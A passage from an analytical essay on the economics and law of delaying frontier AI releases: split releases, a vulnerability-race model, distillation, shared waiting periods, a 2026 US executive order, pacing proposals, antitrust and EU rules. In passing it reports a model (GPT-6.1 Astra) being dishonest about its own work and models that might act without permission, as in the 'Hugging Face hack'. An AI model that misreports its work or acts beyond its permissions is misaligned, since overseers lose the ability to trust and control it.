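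In terms of the stopping rule, a split release lets the developer collect most of the daily and one-time gains from a launch while it keeps testing the dangerous functions. This works only if the dangerous abilities can be separated from the useful ones. Hacking and virus design are fairly narrow subjects that a classifier can recognise. GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its own work could come up in any task, so OpenAI could not have fixed it by blocking a few topics.

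### Using the model internally

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the announcement, according to the reference page *Claude Mythos Preview*. By the summer, Claude was doing a large part of the company's technical work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also describes an experiment in which Claude chose what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

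AI has sped up research less than one might expect from the share of code it writes. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and then interpret the results.

These figures compare working with AI to working without it. A developer deciding when to release a model needs to know how much faster its researchers work with the new model than with the old one, and nobody has published that figure. If the difference were 20%, Anthropic would have gained about 13 days of extra progress over the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, that is about half a point, whereas a new leader typically beats the old one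 by two points.

A more basic problem with treating internal use as a reward for waiting is that the developer's staff can use the model just as much after it goes on sale. The developer would have made the 13 days of progress either way. Internal use makes an unreleased model valuable, but it reduces what the developer loses by delaying only if release would take some of that value away.

Withholding a general release might help a developer keep its lead in two ways. It leaves researchers computing power that customers would otherwise use, which matters a lot to a company as short of hardware as OpenAI and Anthropic were in summer 2026. It also prevents competitors' engineers from buying access to the model and using it to speed up their own work. Either effect could be larger than the half point above, but there are no public figures for them.

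Delaying a model's release while using it internally is also not safe, as the Hugging Face hack showed. A developer that holds a model back because it might act without permission gains little safety if thousands of its employees are running it.

### The Oracle's Gambit

Should a developer with a dangerous model give it to defenders first, to everybody at once, or to nobody? Landolt and colleagues try to answer this in *The Oracle's Gambit* by modelling a contest over flaws in software. The developer moves first and commits to a release date. A defender and an attacker then compete, each using the best model available to them. The developer's payoff is

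U = u − cℓ

Here u is the defender's welfare, a negative number that is mostly the damage from attacks, c is the penalty for each week of delay, and ℓ is the number of weeks the developer keeps the model from the attacker. ℓ is 0 if the developer releases to everyone at once, W if it gives defenders a head start of W weeks, and 48, the length of the game, if it withholds the model from both sides.

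Each side attempts one step a week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work out an exploit from the patch once it has shipped. Once it has an exploit, the attacker can strike every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch.

The nine weeks come from data on how long software companies take to fix vulnerabilities. The chances of success at each step are much less certain. Landolt and colleagues got them from five simulated experts, all of them versions of GPT-5.1 with different instructions, who converted benchmark results into weekly probabilities:

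| Step | With Opus 4.6 | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 31% chance of success each week takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. Adding up the average times for each step gives the total time to an exploit or a patch. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker has a working exploit after about 7 weeks and the defender ships a patch after about 10. If the defender has a head start and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks, so the patch usually comes first.

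If there are two flaws to fix and the developer loses 0.05 units for each week of delay, the best head start for the defender is 24 weeks. One unit is the damage an exploit does in a week when nobody has installed the patch. Compared with immediate release, the defender gains 3.48 units and the developer loses 1.2 from the delay, for a net gain of about 2.3. Withholding the model from everyone gives the defender no advantage over the attacker and increases the developer's loss. With a single flaw, the typical best head start for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also varied the experts' estimates at random for four successive upgrades, and for each upgrade a head start was the best option in 80% to 95% of cases.

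The delay cost is an assumption, since no public data exist on it. The payoff also counts all of the defender's losses as the developer's own. If the developer cared about only a quarter of them, the 24-week head start would be worth 0.87 units to it but cost 1.2, so it would choose a shorter head start or none. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may wait less than would be best for society.

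Leaving out rival developers is a bigger problem. If a lead has a 90-day half-life, the chance that no other company releases a better model within 24 weeks is only about 27%, so the developer would probably lose its one-time gain.

A rival can also end the defender's head start, because delaying a release no longer protects anyone once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models on the ECI by an average of four months since January 2026. If the same lag applies to hacking, which the ECI doesn't measure separately, attackers could download a comparable model after about four months. That would be about six weeks before a 24-week head start ended, but after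 a 12-week head start had ended.

Once rivals are considered, there is still a case for giving defenders early access, but little case for making everyone else wait half a year. Landolt and colleagues leave rivals and public versions with safeguards to future work, though including such versions would help their argument. Anthropic gave defenders nine weeks with Mythos Preview and then sold Fable 5 to the public with its hacking abilities blocked. As long as the safeguards held, attackers were still a generation behind and Anthropic was no longer losing most of its sales.

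### Does releasing a model help competitors catch up?

Releasing a model exposes it to distillation, in which competitors train their own models on its answers. Google says that one group sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy its reasoning, according to Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Delaying a release also holds back imitators, so how much a developer loses by waiting depends partly on how much its competitors rely on copying.

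Estimates of how fast others catch up vary widely. The Fast Company article describes competitors matching the best models within weeks. Its main example is GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released within a week of Opus 4.6. But GLM-5 was nine points below Opus 4.6 in Epoch AI's June scores, a gap of nearly eight months at the usual pace of progress. GLM-5 also came out too soon to have copied Opus 4.6, and according to the article, nobody has suggested that it did.

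Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. By their count, an open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot AI, then passed Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in six. Kimi K2.6 also ranks above Opus 4.5 on the ECI, but GLM-5.2 is a point behind GPT-5.2, so the second result depends on the choice of benchmarks. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend, and going from 8.5 months to six is well short of halving.

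Benchmarks may also overstate how close the followers are. Cloutier and colleagues say Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on their own combined tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They think developers can raise their scores on public benchmarks by training on very similar tasks. A customer who relies on those scores would conclude that the gap had closed before it had.

None of these figures shows how much catching up depends on release. Mythos Preview is a partial test, because OpenAI was not among the named partners and had no public version to copy. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic's April 7 announcement, and *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post, reports that the two models tied in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that the version partners received was much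 better at writing exploits. Even so, OpenAI got close without copying, since it must have done nearly all the work on GPT-5.5 before the announcement.

Kimi K3 provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It had passed Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests by August 21, at most 73 days after Fable 5's release. That would be remarkably fast if Moonshot began catching up only when it could first use the model. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview gives 136 days, about four and a half months, which is close to the time Kimi K2.6 took to pass Opus 4.5. Holding the model back for two months doesn't seem to have extended Anthropic's lead by that much.

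Copying has also had little effect on who holds first place, because the open-weight developers most often accused of it have never led the ECI. They put more pressure on a leader's prices than on its rank, because their models are nearly as good and much cheaper. A developer worried about this can try to block copying directly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's classifiers, without delaying the launch.

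## Could shared rules remove the penalty for waiting?

Partner access and internal use reduce what a developer loses by delaying a general release, but a competitor can still take first place in the meantime. A rule that made every developer wait equally long would remove most of that risk, because it would delay all launches by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

### Two developers and a 30-day wait

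Suppose developer A finishes a model today that would take first place, and developer B will finish a better one in 20 days. As in the earlier examples, taking first place brings a one-time gain of $50 million, plus $1 million for each day in the lead. A's new model also earns $0.5 million a day more than its old one, whether or not it leads.

| Who waits 30 days | A launches | B launches | A's time in first place | Cost to A |
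|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 0 | Day 20 | 20 days | None |
| Only A | Day 30 | Day 20 | None | $85 million |
| Both | Day 30 | Day 50 | 20 days | $15 million |

A loses the one-time gain, 20 days of daily gains and 30 days of extra sales if it waits alone, but only the extra sales if both developers wait. Even then, $15 million overstates the loss if the rule also delays A's next model, because the current model stays on sale a month longer and A earns the same money a month later. A permanent 30-day rule therefore postpones each developer's earnings by about one month in total, rather than by another month with every model.

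Developers could want such a rule purely out of self-interest. In the earlier preemption example, one developer feared being second and cut its testing so short that doing so cancelled out the whole $40 million gain from being first. If a rule required the full 60 days of testing, both developers would launch fully tested models on the same day. Each would have an even chance of the $40 million, so each would be $20 million better off on average.

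A and B would still struggle to keep an unenforced agreement. If B waits and A doesn't, A leads for 50 days and earns $45 million more than if both had waited. If B doesn't wait, A saves $85 million by not waiting either. A therefore does better by launching at once whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies, none of which can easily slow down alone.

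### What would break the arrangement

Now suppose a third company, C, has not agreed to wait and on day 25 launches a model better than A's. A launches on day 30, never leads, and loses the full $85 million, just as if it had waited alone.

How much outsiders matter depends on how often they would take the lead. Suppose the half-life is 90 days, everyone except outsiders waits 30 days, and outsiders account for a share x of the launches that would overtake a developer. The share of the expected value of first place that the developer loses is

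1 − 2^(−30x/90)

Under a shared rule, the penalty for waiting is about 4.5% if developers outside the rule account for a fifth of competing launches and 11% if they account for half, compared with 21% for a developer that waits alone. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have led the ECI since GPT-4, so a rule covering just those three would probably have removed most of the penalty.

Developers may also test at different speeds. Suppose the rule sets a safety standard rather than a fixed number of days, and A needs 45 days to meet it while B needs 15. B then launches on day 35 and A on day 45, so A loses first place. This does give companies a reason to get better at testing. A fixed period preserves the order of release, but a developer that could meet the standard in ten days gains nothing by doing so, and one that needs 45 may launch before it has finished testing.

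Secret preparation is harder to police. A fixed wait needs a starting date, and only the developer knows when its model is finished. If B registers an unfinished model today and keeps training it, B can launch the better version on day 30, the same day as A, so A never leads. To prevent this, an inspector would have to check that the model B launches is the one it registered. The wait also gives every company more time to build a lead in secret, a problem that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* raises.

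### The US order of June 2026

The United States has come closest to a common waiting period with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, makes that decision using classified benchmarks. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners".

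The order's wording places the review window earlier than some news reports do. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), for example, describes a review before public release. Under the order, a developer that gave partners a nine-week head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, could end up showing the model to the government about three months before the public could use it.

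The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the order's terms. The order does not require developers to wait for the government's opinion, and under Section 3(c), the framework cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). PBS reports that Trump worried such a policy could reduce America's technological lead.

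Drafts of the order reportedly called for a wait of up to 90 days, while companies wanted about 14. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the final figure drew attention because of this earlier reporting. If the expected value of first place halves every 90 days, a developer waiting alone would lose 10% of it in 14 days and 50% in 90. Most of that difference would disappear if its main competitors all had to wait too. The dispute over length therefore makes more sense if companies doubted that everyone would wait equally, though they would still have lost some sales during a longer common wait.

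Developers can limit the delay by planning ahead. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises them to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. If the government can start reviewing a nearly finished model while the company runs its own tests, the review may not delay the launch.

### A secret, voluntary framework

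Officials completed the framework in August, but the White House decided to show it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* explains that the order requires secrecy only for the cyber benchmarks and neither requires nor forbids publication of the rest. The White House declined to comment. Forlini (2026) suggests in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House may have had national security reasons or may not have wanted input from outside experts, but nobody has confirmed either.

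A good argument for keeping the benchmarks secret is that a developer that knew the tests could train its model to score just below the threshold. That doesn't justify hiding how long reviews last or what the government may do with a model. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, a coalition from the left and right was asking the government to publish it, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Officials had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview, so large companies could prepare for rules that smaller competitors had never read.

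Secrecy also weakens the case for a common wait. A developer will give up days in first place more readily if it can see its competitors doing the same, but under this framework it can't tell whether a competitor gave the government 30 days, three or none. Since the scheme is voluntary, a company in A's position still does best by skipping it, at least if it cares only about lost sales and lost rank.

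Developers have other reasons to take part. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) who analyzed the order expect a voluntary scheme that many companies join to become a standard that everyone is supposed to meet. A company that stayed out could then look reckless, particularly if its model later caused harm. The government also has stronger tools than a voluntary scheme. In June, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the July launch of GPT-5.6, and that Google let officials use its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it.

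These pressures may get companies to take part, but they don't make all developers wait the same amount of time. Ropes & Gray also warns that companies chosen as trusted partners could gain an advantage over those left out, and that foreign developers may be reluctant to hand their models to an American intelligence agency. That reluctance makes it likely that some of the developers who don't take part will be Chinese.

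The White House and the companies have since agreed on other steps. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On December 3, 2026, the government's AI task force and company leaders set the first deadlines under this nonbinding accord (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

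None of those deadlines requires developers to wait before releasing a model. Auditors could make such a requirement more practical later, because someone would have to check when a model was finished and whether its developer changed it afterwards.

### What the developers propose

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one. Verification tools are the obvious example, because without them a company can't tell whether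 its competitors are keeping to an agreement.

In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, and argued that companies could gain this time by coordinating, without giving up their commercial advantage.

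In November, Amodei turned this into five principles for legislation, one of which is a "speed limit" on AI that builds AI. The law would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The limit applies to internal use, so the developer could still sell the model to the public on the first day and take first place with it. The rule might even encourage an early launch, since sales would be one of the few ways the developer could benefit from the model during the wait.

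The speed limit would slow the next model instead. If a new model made research 20% faster than the old one did, as in the earlier calculation, a developer that went 60 to 90 days without it would lose 12 to 18 days of progress. That is 0.5 to 0.7 ECI points, well below a new leader's typical margin. A larger speed-up, which is what Amodei is worried about, would increase the loss.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, it has also delayed pretraining its next model, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks. Parekh calculates that the 14 days set Anthropic back about three days of progress per model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. If AI needs six more generations to reach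 the dangerous level, which Häggström considers an optimistic assumption, the waits add up to only 84 days.

Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, after falling below their initial sale price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that shareholders expected a unilateral slowdown to ruin the company.

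OpenAI proposed a different kind of rule on the same day, November 30. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time.

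A capability limit can erase even a long lead, whereas an equal wait for every company would preserve it. The first company to reach the limit has to stop there until it can prove its safeguards, while its competitors keep advancing toward it. The next lead then goes to the company that proves its safeguards first, which would reward fast and convincing safety work in a way that current rankings don't.

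The rule needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, an idea from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's perplexity figures on December 4 and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it much better at predicting text. This objection is serious because OpenAI itself paused this kind of training after the Hugging Face hack.

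### Who would benefit?

Critics ask whether the companies proposing these rules would gain from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If all developers wait equally long, the leader is protected from being overtaken while it tests. Its lead lasts no longer than if nobody had waited, so a shared rule benefits the leader mainly in comparison with waiting alone.

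David Sacks argued in September that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He has a point about short delays, because OpenAI held Astra back without any agreement and still took first place. But a company that waits alone doesn't get the benefits of waiting together. In the two-developer example, the same 30-day delay costs A $85 million without B's cooperation and $15 million with it.

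Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests. The Patriot Post's opinion piece *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that the companies want to suspend antitrust law so they can "form a cartel". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a cold reception for the plan outside Anthropic.

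The charge applies more to some parts of the plan than to others. Audits, risk reports and resident evaluators cost roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so they burden small developers more. A wait only for models that advance the frontier would mostly affect the largest companies, including Anthropic. Congress could reduce the burden on small developers by exempting those whose models are well behind the frontier until they catch up.

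### Would Chinese developers gain?

Another objection is that if American companies wait and Chinese companies don't, the Chinese companies will catch up. How serious this is depends on whether the rule delays releases or slows research.

A 30-day wait before American releases would narrow the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, most of them Chinese, from four months to about three. This would be a one-time reduction, and American developers would still have their newest models four months before comparable open-weight models appeared. To the extent that Chinese developers learn from released models, the wait would delay them too. Chinese developers could win some customers, but an American model would probably still rank first.

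A limit on using new models for research is different because the delay builds up with every generation. If each wait delays a company's progress by 12 to 18 days and the company goes through three generations a year, it loses 36 to 54 days a year. Assuming that Chinese developers didn't slow down at all, a four-month lead would then last two to three years, which is enough time to negotiate.

For a much longer slowdown, the objection is hard to answer without a treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because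 authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he supports talks with China alongside export controls, and praised the White House for agreeing on a hotline for AI incidents.

### Competition law

Companies that agreed to delay their releases might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output are among these. A promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to hold every finished model for 30 days would be milder than a pause in development, but it would still be an agreement between competitors about when to bring products to market.

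Safety may not be a valid defence in an antitrust case. When an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government promised not to.

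The agreements most likely to work also carry the most legal risk. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement, but no company can be sure that the others will pause. Companies could instead each sign a separate contract with a shared auditor that runs tests and triggers pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still delay another company's product. A formal pact is the riskiest because the commitments, inspections and penalties needed to make it work are also evidence of a conspiracy.

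Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. In a September letter released by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. Without legal protection, a company that accepted could be sued for doing what those lawmakers had asked. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

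Congress could remove most of the problem by requiring the wait by law, since companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term. More modestly, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain in new guidelines when a safety agreement would get a full hearing. They have already opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors.

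### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act binds everyone who sells AI models there, including American and Chinese companies. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also document the model, test it for dangerous behaviour (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the most serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

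The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing such a model in the EU. The Act also sets no minimum testing period, and the developer still chooses most of its tests, decides when the remaining risk is acceptable and picks the launch date. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to give the Commission a written safety report by the time they launch. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or recall a model.

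The Act therefore gives developers the same duties without requiring them all to wait the same length of time before a release. A company that tests faster, or less thoroughly, can still launch first. It can also launch in the United States while it finishes its European paperwork. Doing so would lose it some European sales, but it could take first place on the day of the US launch because rankings include models released anywhere.

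Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than through a system of approvals, and Europe is also about to try this. The EU's strict product liability rules start on December 9, 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under strict liability, people harmed by a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was careless.

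Liability doesn't depend on what competitors do, so it avoids both the prisoner's dilemma and the antitrust problem. In the earlier worked example, a developer that paid for all the harm it caused would test for 28 days longer than one that paid for a quarter of it, even if no competitor waited. But a court can only make a company pay for harm that somebody can trace to its model, and only up to what the company owns. Liability therefore works reasonably well for a leak of customer data, but it gives a developer much less reason to keep testing for a disaster that would cause far more damage than it could pay for.
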